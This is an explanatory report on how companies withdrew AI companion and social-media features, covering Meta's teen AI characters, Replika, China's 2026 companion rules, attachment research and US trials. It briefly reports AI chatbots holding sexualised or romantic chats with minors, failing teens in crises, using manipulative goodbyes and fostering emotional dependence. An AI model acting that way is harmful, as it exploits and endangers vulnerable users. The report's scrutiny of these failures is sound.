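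Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and told Horwitz that it had removed the passages permitting flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The company also said the document had not complied with its broader policies. That is hard to reconcile with the approval of three departments, whose lawyers and policy staff would normally notice such a conflict. The standards were also close to the position in the February 2024 summary, since both limited explicit material and placed few limits on other content.

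### How Meta withdrew the characters

Meta then restricted teenagers' use in stages.

| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Changed the bots' behaviour after the Journal's investigation |
| August 2025 | Removed the passages on romance with children from its standards after questions from Reuters |
| By 17 October 2025 | Limited teenagers to a small group of characters and changed replies on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders |
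| 17 October 2025 | Announced parental controls for early 2026 |
| 23 January 2026 | Announced the suspension of teenagers' access to all AI characters |
| April 2026 | Let parents see what topics teenagers raised with AI inside Meta's apps |
| July 2026 | Announced alerts to parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide |
| 5 October 2026 | Extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app |

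Meta had already changed the bots' replies when *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) set out the company's plans for parents. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that teenagers could talk only to characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and that characters should not discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them in inappropriate ways. Earlier that week, Meta had also begun to base its AI's replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over.

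The planned controls would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters, block particular characters and see what topics their children discussed, but parents could not turn off the assistant. This was less than the staff had asked for in 2024, which was a way to turn off generative AI altogether. The controls also left the decision to parents, so a child whose parents never opened the settings would keep the characters.

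The suspension reversed that default. Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that the suspension covered everyone who had given Meta a teenager's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction system classified as teenagers. Meta announced the suspension on 23 January, and access was to end "in the coming weeks".

Meta described the suspension as temporary. Bloomberg's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) described a planned version for teenagers that would keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. The existing characters open to teenagers were already supposed to keep to those topics, so it is largely unclear from this description what would be new apart from the parental controls.

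By 12 July 2026, almost six months later, Meta had not updated its original post with any news of the characters' return. Its later measures deal mainly with supervision of AI chats in general. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) covers the suicide alerts, and Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) describes the October tools. Parents can see the topics a teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. They can also choose a setting that further limits what the AI will discuss.

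When Meta suspended its AI characters for teenagers, they kept access to its assistant, which Meta offered as a substitute with age-appropriate protections on by default. It may be a close substitute for some teenagers, because a general assistant can also give sympathy and advice. Common Sense Media had tested both the assistant and the companions and found that their safety systems failed when teenagers were at their most vulnerable, so the suspension still left teenagers with a chatbot the group had found unsafe.

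### Whether disclosure changed the decision

A senator and Meta's own staff raised the problem before the press did. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots on 27 September 2023, and staff were arguing for parental controls by March 2024. Meta announced such controls 19 months later. By contrast, it changed the bots within days of the Journal's investigation and rewrote its standards within weeks of being asked about them.

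In a 2025 letter, the Office of Senator Markey argued that Meta did not revise the standards until Reuters made them public. Meta actually revised them shortly before the report came out, when it knew that Reuters had the document. This doesn't weaken Markey's argument, because Meta already knew the wording of a rule its own lawyers had approved. The only change was that the public was about to read it.

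The April changes are slightly different, because managers may not have known before the Journal's tests that the bots would have explicit chats with minors. A company can ban such chats and wrongly assume that its bots follow the rule. But staff had already warned that the bots could have sexual conversations, so the tests at most confirmed a known risk.

The reasons for the January suspension are less clear. The New Mexico documents came out three days after the announcement, so public reaction to them can't have caused it. But Meta knew what it had handed over to the state and could expect the documents to be used at the trial, which began on 2 February. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about the chatbots. Another trial over harm to children, in Los Angeles, was due to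 start the week after the announcement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general had also put pressure on Meta by opening investigations into it and other chatbot makers in the preceding months. Character.AI's ban had made a suspension easier, since Meta would not be the only large company to take characters away from teenagers.

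Meta says it was already rebuilding the product. It had announced in October, before the state's documents became public, that the parental controls would arrive early in 2026. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a company statement that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. Meta presented the suspension as a way of keeping its promise, because the new characters would have the controls from the start.

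This has some merit. A company that has promised parents a way to turn off the characters may not want teenagers using them before that control exists, and engineers would waste effort building controls for a product they were about to replace. The October plan also shows that Meta had dropped its resistance to parental controls at least three months before the suspension.

But the October plan came two months after the Reuters report, so it isn't evidence that Meta would have acted without the report. Rebuilding the characters also doesn't explain why only teenagers lost access to the old ones while adults could keep using them. Meta must have considered the risk to teenagers, or the risk to itself of letting them continue, serious enough to justify cutting off their access for an unknown period.

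New evidence of harm is the least supported explanation. Meta cited no study of its own characters and no figures on how teenagers used them, though by January its managers would certainly have known that several families had sued other companies over teenagers' deaths. Fear of disclosure explains the first two changes well. The approaching trials are the most likely reason for the suspension's timing, and the unfinished parental controls probably made the suspension easier to justify.

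Meta probably gave up much less than Character.AI did. Open-ended chat was Character.AI's main feature, while a teenager who lost Meta's characters could still scroll through Instagram, message friends and ask the assistant for help. If Clegg was right about what teenagers would want from the companions, Meta had also removed much of their appeal months earlier, when it limited teenagers to characters about subjects such as schoolwork and sport, so there may have been little engagement left to lose by January.

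### The New Mexico ruling

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court considered Meta's chatbots in the second part of the trial, which a judge heard without a jury. Its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes a finding that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised conversations with the chatbots. The finding relies on May testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse the bots and about the dangers to users under 18. The finding doesn't include an estimate of how many teenagers had such conversations.

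Judge Bryan Biedscheid's order of 6 August 2026 includes restrictions on AI chatbots. According to PBS, the order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. Other states may follow. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over its social media apps later in August, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

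## Companion features removed under regulators' rules in Italy and China

Regulators came much closer to making the decision themselves in Italy in 2023 and China in 2026 than in the earlier cases, where they were one source of pressure among several. An Italian order led the companion app Replika to remove erotic role-play, and new Chinese rules led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to close the custom characters in their chatbots. The companies still had some choice. They removed more than the regulators had clearly demanded, and Replika and ByteDance each kept part of the feature.

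### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The authority cited reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content on the app (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Luka, Replika's parent company, had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

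Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play from Replika for users everywhere, without warning them. The feature came with a subscription costing $19.99 a month or $69.96 a year. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. A companion that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". Users reportedly didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord, many wrote that they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

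The order applied to Italians' data, so it doesn't explain why adults in other countries lost the feature. Luka may have expected other regulators to object to the same weak age checks, or it may have found it easier to run one version of the app.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored. The Italian authority hadn't withdrawn its objection, and the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026. De Freitas and colleagues describe the restoration as a response to the outcry. Luka also had a commercial reason, because it depended on subscriptions and users were demanding refunds. Posts mentioning a refund in Replika's Reddit communities rose from 3 between 1 January and 2 February to 321 in the rest of February.

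*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 after a long investigation. The fine exceeds the revenue from 70,000 annual subscriptions. It came two years after Luka removed the companion features, so only the threat of a penalty could have influenced that decision.

### What China's rules forbid

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released draft rules for AI companions on 27 December 2025, as Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* reported. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cited the American Character.AI case, and in September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the technology's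 risks.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The full text, available in Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes these provisions:

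| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 8 | Do not indulge users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Do not manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests |
| 10 | Do not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction |
| 14 | Do not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Get a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14 |
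| 16 | Let users copy and delete their chat records |
| 18 | Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
| 19 | Stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation |
| 20 | Tell users in advance before closing a service or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly |
| 22 | Assess safety before launch, and when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users |

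Article 19 would prohibit the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas's audit found on five of six companion apps.

China's rules don't ban AI partners for adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companions for elderly people. But Article 8 doesn't define "excessive" indulgence, and a company can't easily tell when a comforting character has started to damage someone's friendships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the required safety assessment covers time spent on a service but doesn't treat emotional dependence as a separate category.

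Article 8 also prohibits a long list of content, from pornography and violence to material that endangers national security or contradicts "socialist core values". User-made characters are therefore especially risky for a company, because it is responsible for what the characters write. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, already had more than 8 million of them in May 2024, far too many for staff to review one by one.

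### How the companies responded

Tencent closed the custom characters in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), Doubao told users on 3 July that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July, and Alibaba's Qwen announced a similar closure on 4 July. Doubao's users had 12 days' notice. Qwen's users may have had only six, because The Next Web reported that Qwen would disable human-like and user-made characters on 10 July, though other outlets gave 15 July for both chatbots.

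Doubao's notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", but Chinese state media said the closures were meant to comply with the rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that Alibaba was taking the feature offline until it could work out how to comply. Lv's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (2026) reported that both companies also cited uncertainty about the rules. Less than two weeks before the rules took effect, regulators had not yet published detailed standards.

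The fines were too small to explain the closures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, and app stores can remove it. Because the characters were inside Doubao, a dispute over one companion character could have disrupted a chatbot that 382 million people used each month.

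Analysts quoted by Lv expected other companies to move such characters into separate apps for the same reason. ByteDance already had one, Maoxiang, and Doubao directed its users there. Maoxiang's monthly users had fallen from a peak above 6 million to about 3.9 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*. That was about 1% of Doubao's monthly users. A Maoxiang subscription costs 25 yuan a month, so ByteDance also had a commercial reason to send people to the app, although nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. The two apps' servers aren't connected, and users suspected that a transferred character would not be the one they knew.

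The move took companions out of an app that many people used for other things, but it may have done little to keep minors away from them. Just Security found that, under Maoxiang's privacy policy as updated on 15 July, the platform "may" require age verification, and that users could trigger its minor mode by identifying themselves as underage. In that mode, only four characters remain, all of them tutors. A teenager who registers with an adult's phone number or ID can avoid those limits. Some smaller companion apps also kept running unchanged.

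### Users' accounts and objections

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a postgraduate student in Kunming who chatted with a video game character for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". She understood why the company had to respond to the rules, but thought it had disregarded what users had put into these relationships.

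Another user, Chen, had based a character on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. After the closure, she tried moving the character to Maoxiang and paid to create another version on a rival platform, but neither felt the same. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back. Her account supports the regulators' concern about dependence but also suggests that closing one service may not end the dependence.

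ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some users uninstalled the apps in protest, some uploaded old chats to other apps to recreate their partners, and some urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security.

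Some users proposed real-name checks or paid access as alternatives to closure. These measures might have kept more children out, but the rules also prohibit inducing emotional dependence in adults, who could still use the companions. Charging for access could also give a company a stronger reason to encourage attachment.

Many Chinese people also suspected that the government wanted women to stop spending time with virtual boyfriends and have children. The government does encourage people to have more children, but nobody has produced evidence that this policy led to the rules. Experts told the Associated Press that the rules came from concern about suicides in the United States and a Chinese tradition of regulating problems before they develop.

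Some companies warned that rigid rules would hold back innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). A therapist raised a different concern in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. If the statement in that title is true, closing a companion takes away a benefit as well as a risk, especially for people with nobody else to talk to. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that she favoured better regulation over outright bans. She said a company that closes a character should give users ways to mourn it, save their memories and move the character elsewhere.

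### What researchers have measured

De Freitas and colleagues ran five main studies of attachment to AI companions, two of them surveys of Replika users. In one, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated their companion higher than a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, though lower than a close family member. In the other, 120 users imagined permanently losing Replika and other things, and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Participants expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn the app less. Both surveys recruited people through Replika's online communities, and the company's chief executive helped distribute the second, so the participants were probably more attached than the average user.

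To see how people reacted to the real removal, the researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023. They compared posts before 3 February with those from that day onwards:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

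An ordinary seasonal change could also make posts more negative, so the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point in 2022. The difference between those changes estimates the effect of the event:

11 − (−1) = 12 percentage points

Negative posts did not rise similarly after Replika released a different feature in June 2023. The removal is therefore a much more likely explanation for the rise that followed it than the season or a general dislike of updates.

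The mental health figures are less certain. The share of posts mentioning such problems rose fivefold, but from only four posts. Software identified these posts by phrases such as "I feel alone", which people also use when they aren't ill. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. They found explicit descriptions of mental health struggles in 34, and in 32 of those the writer blamed changes to Replika.

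A later study by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour, covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Boles reports that negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed companion features, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health.

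The daily averages in the earlier Replika study imply that negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of the total, roughly half the increase in the later study. In both studies, the share after the removal was about 38%, so they differ almost entirely in the starting figure, perhaps because they selected or classified posts differently.

The posts also can't show how many users became worse off, because upset people have more reason to join a forum than people who are indifferent or relieved to have stopped. An influx of angry customers could make the average post much more negative even if no existing member became sadder.

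Long-term harm is harder still to measure. The first study stopped collecting posts at the end of February, before Luka restored erotic role-play, so it can't show whether the restoration helped. The later study covered only 30 days after each update, so it could miss later changes, such as a person grieving for a month and then spending more time with friends, or appearing fine at first and becoming lonelier later.

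### Notice, exports and exceptions

The research offers some help with how to withdraw a companion, especially on whether to let existing users go back. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 320 users of different companion apps, most of whom saw their companion as a friend. The researchers asked them to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. They then rated how much they would mourn the original companion:

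| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 8 | 16 |
| Companion became cold | 51 | 39 |

For people whose companion became cold, the option reduced expected mourning by nearly 12 points, or 0.44 of a standard deviation (the typical spread between people's answers). This is a moderate effect, and they still expected to mourn much more than people whose companion hadn't changed. In that unchanged group, expected mourning was low, but the option doubled it, perhaps by making people suspect a hidden change. The experiment measured what people thought they would feel, so it can't show how much the real restoration relieved Replika's users.

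Luka's exception for existing users was probably easier to justify than giving erotic role-play back to everyone. New customers had no relationship to lose, and withholding the feature from them would prevent some future attachments. But the exception also covered people who already depended on the feature, which would defeat the purpose if the feature was removed to protect the most attached users. The exception was most reasonable for adults who lost the feature because of a concern about minors, provided that Luka could tell adults from minors.

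Evidence on advance notice is weaker because nobody has randomly given some users more warning than others. Negative posts rose more after Replika's unannounced removal than after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance. But Replika is built for intimacy while ChatGPT is mainly a general assistant, and advertising GPT-5 wasn't the same as telling people that GPT-4o would disappear. The #keep4o protesters also objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. Do and colleagues compared such changes and found that loneliness rose more when companies didn't help users through the transition, which gives some support for offering that help.

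Several weeks' notice before removing a feature would let people say goodbye and save what they wanted. It would also prolong exposure to a feature the company considers harmful, so the case for that much notice is much weaker when a chatbot is encouraging self-harm than when a rule prohibits a virtual boyfriend. China's rules require notice but don't set a minimum period.

A usable export is easier to recommend. Doubao kept old chats readable until 15 October, and TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that both companies advised users to save important material as screenshots or exported text. If ten messages fit on a screen, Chen would have needed 3,500 screenshots to save her conversations. A single text file would preserve them better and help a user recreate the character elsewhere, although a transcript can't reproduce the original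 model's behaviour. But the file would also make it easier to continue a relationship the regulators consider harmful.

Gradual change is the least tested option. In a supplementary experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people thought removing a companion's facial expressions changed its identity less than making it cold or ending erotic role-play. A company might therefore cause less grief by first removing peripheral features or limiting hours of use, as Character.AI did for teenagers before ending their open-ended chat. Making a character slightly colder every week might be worse, because to the user it would look like a partner gradually losing interest.

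Companies should also be careful about calling a change an upgrade, because even an accurate announcement that a new version is more capable may do little to reassure users. In the researchers' fifth study, 302 companion users imagined technical improvements to their companion. Better language understanding raised expected mourning for the old version only slightly, from 14 to 21. An improvement that let the companion talk to thousands of people and love more than 600 of them at once raised it to 40, although participants recognised both changes as technical improvements.

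### Attachment as a reason to withdraw

China's rules treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm even when the chatbot writes nothing dangerous. American state laws focus mainly on children, suicide and sexual content. Just Security supports China's principle and argues that the United States should also regulate dependence among adults, but it criticises the abrupt closures in China.

Research on Replika offers some support for treating dependence as a harm. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 active users, comparing the year before they first mentioned the app with the year after. Their later posts focused more on their relationships but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared similar users to reduce the influence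 of other causes, but some of those causes may not show up in Reddit posts.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), the paper behind the findings, recommends designs that maintain healthy boundaries and let people confide in a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. It does not conclude that companies should remove companions altogether. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. In his view, the danger is that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does next.

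That danger can be a reason to keep a companion or to withdraw it. Grief after a closure is a reason not to cut off existing users suddenly, but it also shows how much control a company has over people who depend on its product. Delaying a closure can make it more painful. Doubao had 26 million monthly users in May 2024 and 382 million in June 2026, so an earlier closure would probably have affected far fewer people.

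The case for preventing new attachments is therefore stronger than the case for breaking existing ones. Whatever its motive, Luka's exception was consistent with this reasoning, since it restored erotic role-play only to customers who had joined before February. ByteDance did almost the reverse by closing the characters that Doubao's users already had, while still letting adults who have never used an AI companion create one on Maoxiang.

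## Comparable decisions at Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat

Social media companies were deciding whether to drop popular features years before most people had used a chatbot. Some of these decisions are unusually well documented because states and families sued and a former Facebook employee gave Congress thousands of internal pages. Meta, which was called Facebook until late 2021, made three of the best-documented decisions, and Snap, Snapchat's owner, made a fourth.

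| Feature | Who objected | What the company had to go on | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking formula | Its own researchers | Internal studies and tests of a fix | Mark Zuckerberg | Fix adopted for some subjects, resisted for the rest |
| Like counts on Instagram | Instagram staff | Trials with users | Adam Mosseri and Zuckerberg | Users could choose to hide them from 2021 |
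| Filters imitating cosmetic surgery | A design executive and outside experts | Expert opinion | Zuckerberg | Temporary ban lifted |
| Snapchat's speed filter | Parents of crash victims | Crashes, lawsuits and low use | Snap | Removed in June 2021 |

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal charts of the decline and the company's quick response. That December, Facebook decided to rebuild the News Feed, the list of posts each user sees, around a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

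Zuckerberg gave a different reason in public, saying the change was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). He may have believed this, but the charts show that the company also had an engagement problem.

MSI gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Suppose a post about a neighbour's garden gets 100 likes and two substantial comments, which makes 160 points. A post about immigration gets only 20 likes, but also 20 angry-face reactions and 15 substantial comments from people arguing underneath:

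20 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 15 × 30 = 570 points

The real system also accounted for how closely people were connected. But an angry comment could earn a post as many points as a kind one, so the formula favoured posts that started arguments.

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing well while articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, which gave him a reason to blame the formula, but Facebook's own researchers reached a similar conclusion without that incentive. Columbia Journalism Review quotes memos in which they found that the changes were making the News Feed "an angrier place" and that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. They also found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

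The researchers worked on several fixes, including one that reduced the boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of users would reshare. In early tests on civic and health posts, it reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he did not want to if it reduced engagement, according to the documents the Journal reviewed.

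Facebook correctly told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, but this doesn't address the researchers' narrower point about what the formula rewarded. Like OpenAI when it A/B tested the flattering ChatGPT update, Facebook gave more weight to changes in use than to warnings from staff. The warning at Facebook was stronger because staff had measured the problem and tested a remedy.

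After the leak, Zuckerberg said news organisations were using the documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. The person who copied the files did choose which ones to take, and reporters then chose which to use. But the reporters also covered the fix Facebook had adopted, so the selection wasn't entirely one-sided. In an account published by Fortune (2021), the Associated Press similarly concluded that Facebook had abundant data on the harm it caused but was slow to act on it.

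### Like counts on Instagram

In 2019 Instagram began testing hidden like counts under the name Project Daisy. Only the person who posted could still see how many likes a post had. Instagram hoped to relieve the stress that many teenagers felt about the number. According to internal documents, it also wanted to improve the company's reputation.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, supported hiding like counts. A press profile preserved by News Sniffer describes a meeting at which he asked his team, "How do we depressurize the app?" He saw the project as a sign that he had learned from Facebook's mistakes, and the company intended to launch it early in 2020. But brands needed like counts for their advertising, which left Mosseri with a commercial problem to solve.

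In November 2019 Mosseri promised publicly that Instagram would "make decisions that hurt the business" if they were good for people's well-being. In their later complaint against Meta, part of which HackerNoon reproduces, the states contrast this promise with what the company did. In May 2021 Instagram announced a setting that let people hide like counts, but it did not hide them by default, even for young users.

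The trial results gave Meta some support. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. The company said publicly that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others had found them annoying. That mixed response is a reasonable argument for letting each person choose.

The trial was a limited test of the idea, though. People could still see their own counts, so a 14-year-old who worried about getting only nine likes would still have seen that number. An average can also hide a benefit to the most anxious users. If 5% of people felt much better and everyone else felt the same, the average would hardly change.

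The amount of money at stake is less clear. Most of the complaint's paragraphs about the project, including any revenue figures, are blacked out in the copy on HackerNoon. Varnham O'Regan and Huang report in *Behind Instagram Head Adam Mosseri's Mixed Record on Youth Safety* that Mosseri made teenagers' safety a priority but did not always follow through while Instagram was competing with TikTok. Competition is a plausible reason for dropping the default, but a weak well-being result would have made the default hard to defend inside the company even without a rival.

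### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

Some filters on Instagram and Facebook alter a person's face in a photo or video to imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. Meta had temporarily banned these filters, and in November 2019 staff tried to make the ban permanent. Margaret Gould, a vice-president of product design, emailed other executives proposing to "disallow effects that mimic plastic surgery", according to Silicon Republic. She cited mental health experts' concerns about young users.

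Zuckerberg scheduled a meeting on the proposed ban for April 2020, but it was cancelled the day before. The Hill's *Zuckerberg 'vetoed,' 'ignored' plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms* reports that the states allege he vetoed the ban by email that same day and told staff to "relax" or "lift" the temporary one. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little' to keep underage users off* reports that he dismissed the proposal as paternalistic.

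The complaint by the State of Tennessee alleges that experts Meta had hired "overwhelmingly" found that the beauty filters had devastating effects on young women. A lawyer for one plaintiff also raised the filters at a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, where, according to Fortune (2026), lawyers said Meta had convened 18 experts who advised that they could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg acknowledged in his testimony that Meta had briefly disabled the filters.

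In response to the complaint, Meta said that such filters exist on every major social platform and smartphone camera, and that it bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery. This ban would cover a filter that draws a surgeon's dotted lines on a face, but not one that only narrows a girl's nose, even though that could also make her want surgery.

Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a trial, and none of these accounts describes a trial in which Meta compared girls who had the filters with girls who didn't. Zuckerberg could fairly have asked for one before making the ban permanent. Restoring the filters first put the burden of proof on the people who wanted them removed. OpenAI was eventually more cautious with its erotic mode, which it held back partly because evidence was lacking.

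The argument against paternalism is also much stronger for adults than for 13-year-olds. Meta could have kept the ban only for minors, which would have addressed most of the experts' concern about young users and let adults decide for themselves. According to the internal documents about Meta's AI characters, Zuckerberg again preferred fewer restrictions four years later.

### Snapchat's speed filter

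Snapchat's speed filter showed how fast a user was moving when they took a photo or video. In May 2017, three young men, two aged 17 and one aged 20, died in Wisconsin when their car left the road. They had used the filter to record a top speed of 123 miles per hour, and the car hit a tree at 113, according to Social Media Blawg.

Their parents sued Snap in 2019. According to Midpage's case summary, they argued that the filter and Snapchat's reward system together encouraged young people to record themselves driving at more than 100 miles per hour. Snap relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A district court accepted this defence and dismissed the case.

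On 4 May 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. The law professor Eric Goldman (2021) quotes the court's central reasoning in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*. The court said the parents were suing Snap as the manufacturer of a product whose alleged defect was the way the filter and the rewards worked together. Snap could have removed either one without checking or deleting its users' posts, so Section 230 didn't apply. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

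Snap announced about six weeks later that it was removing the filter. It gave low use as the reason, according to Tech Newsday's *Snapchat Removes Its Speed Filter After Backlash* (2021), and said it had already disabled the filter at driving speeds. Both points may well be true, but Snap had itself reduced use by turning the filter into a sticker and moving it to a separate menu, as TechYes' *Snapchat speed filter removal car accidents* reports. OpenAI later reduced use of GPT-4o in much the same way before retiring it.

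The timing suggests that Snap dropped the filter because of the ruling. Two crashes in 2015 had been linked to the filter, including one in Philadelphia that killed three young women, but Snap kept it through several years of lawsuits. Snap removed it soon after losing its best legal defence, by which time the filter drove little engagement.

In March 2022 the district court let the parents' claim proceed. Goldman predicted in a post on that ruling, *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, that other plaintiffs would try to get around Section 230 the same way.

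### The 2026 trials

Thousands of plaintiffs have since sued social-media companies over the design of their products. Courts try a few of these cases first, as bellwethers, to help both sides judge what the rest are worth. The first bellwether in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, Kaley G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing their platforms and failed to warn of the dangers. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, according to Good Morning America. The jury awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta has to pay 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, 30%.

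Her lawyers argued that the platforms' design had harmed her, regardless of what anyone posted there. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google's request for a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026).

Meta called this theory an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The objection has some merit, because an endless feed is only compelling if it has something to watch, so jurors may have found it hard to separate the design from the videos. An appeals court will now have to decide whether the law requires jurors to make that separation.

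Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta also said teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The jury found that the platforms had contributed substantially to one woman's problems, a finding that didn't require them to be the only cause. The verdict leaves open how the platforms affect the average teenager.

| Case | Outcome | Status in early December 2026 |
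|---|---|---|
| Kaley G.M. (Los Angeles) | $6 million verdict | Meta and Google are appealing |
| R.K.C. (Los Angeles) | Settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap; claim against Meta dropped without payment | Over |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Settlements with Meta and Snap during jury selection | Over |
| New Mexico | $375 million penalty and a $567 million fund | Meta has said it will appeal |
| States' federal case (Oakland) | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion | Approved by the judge |

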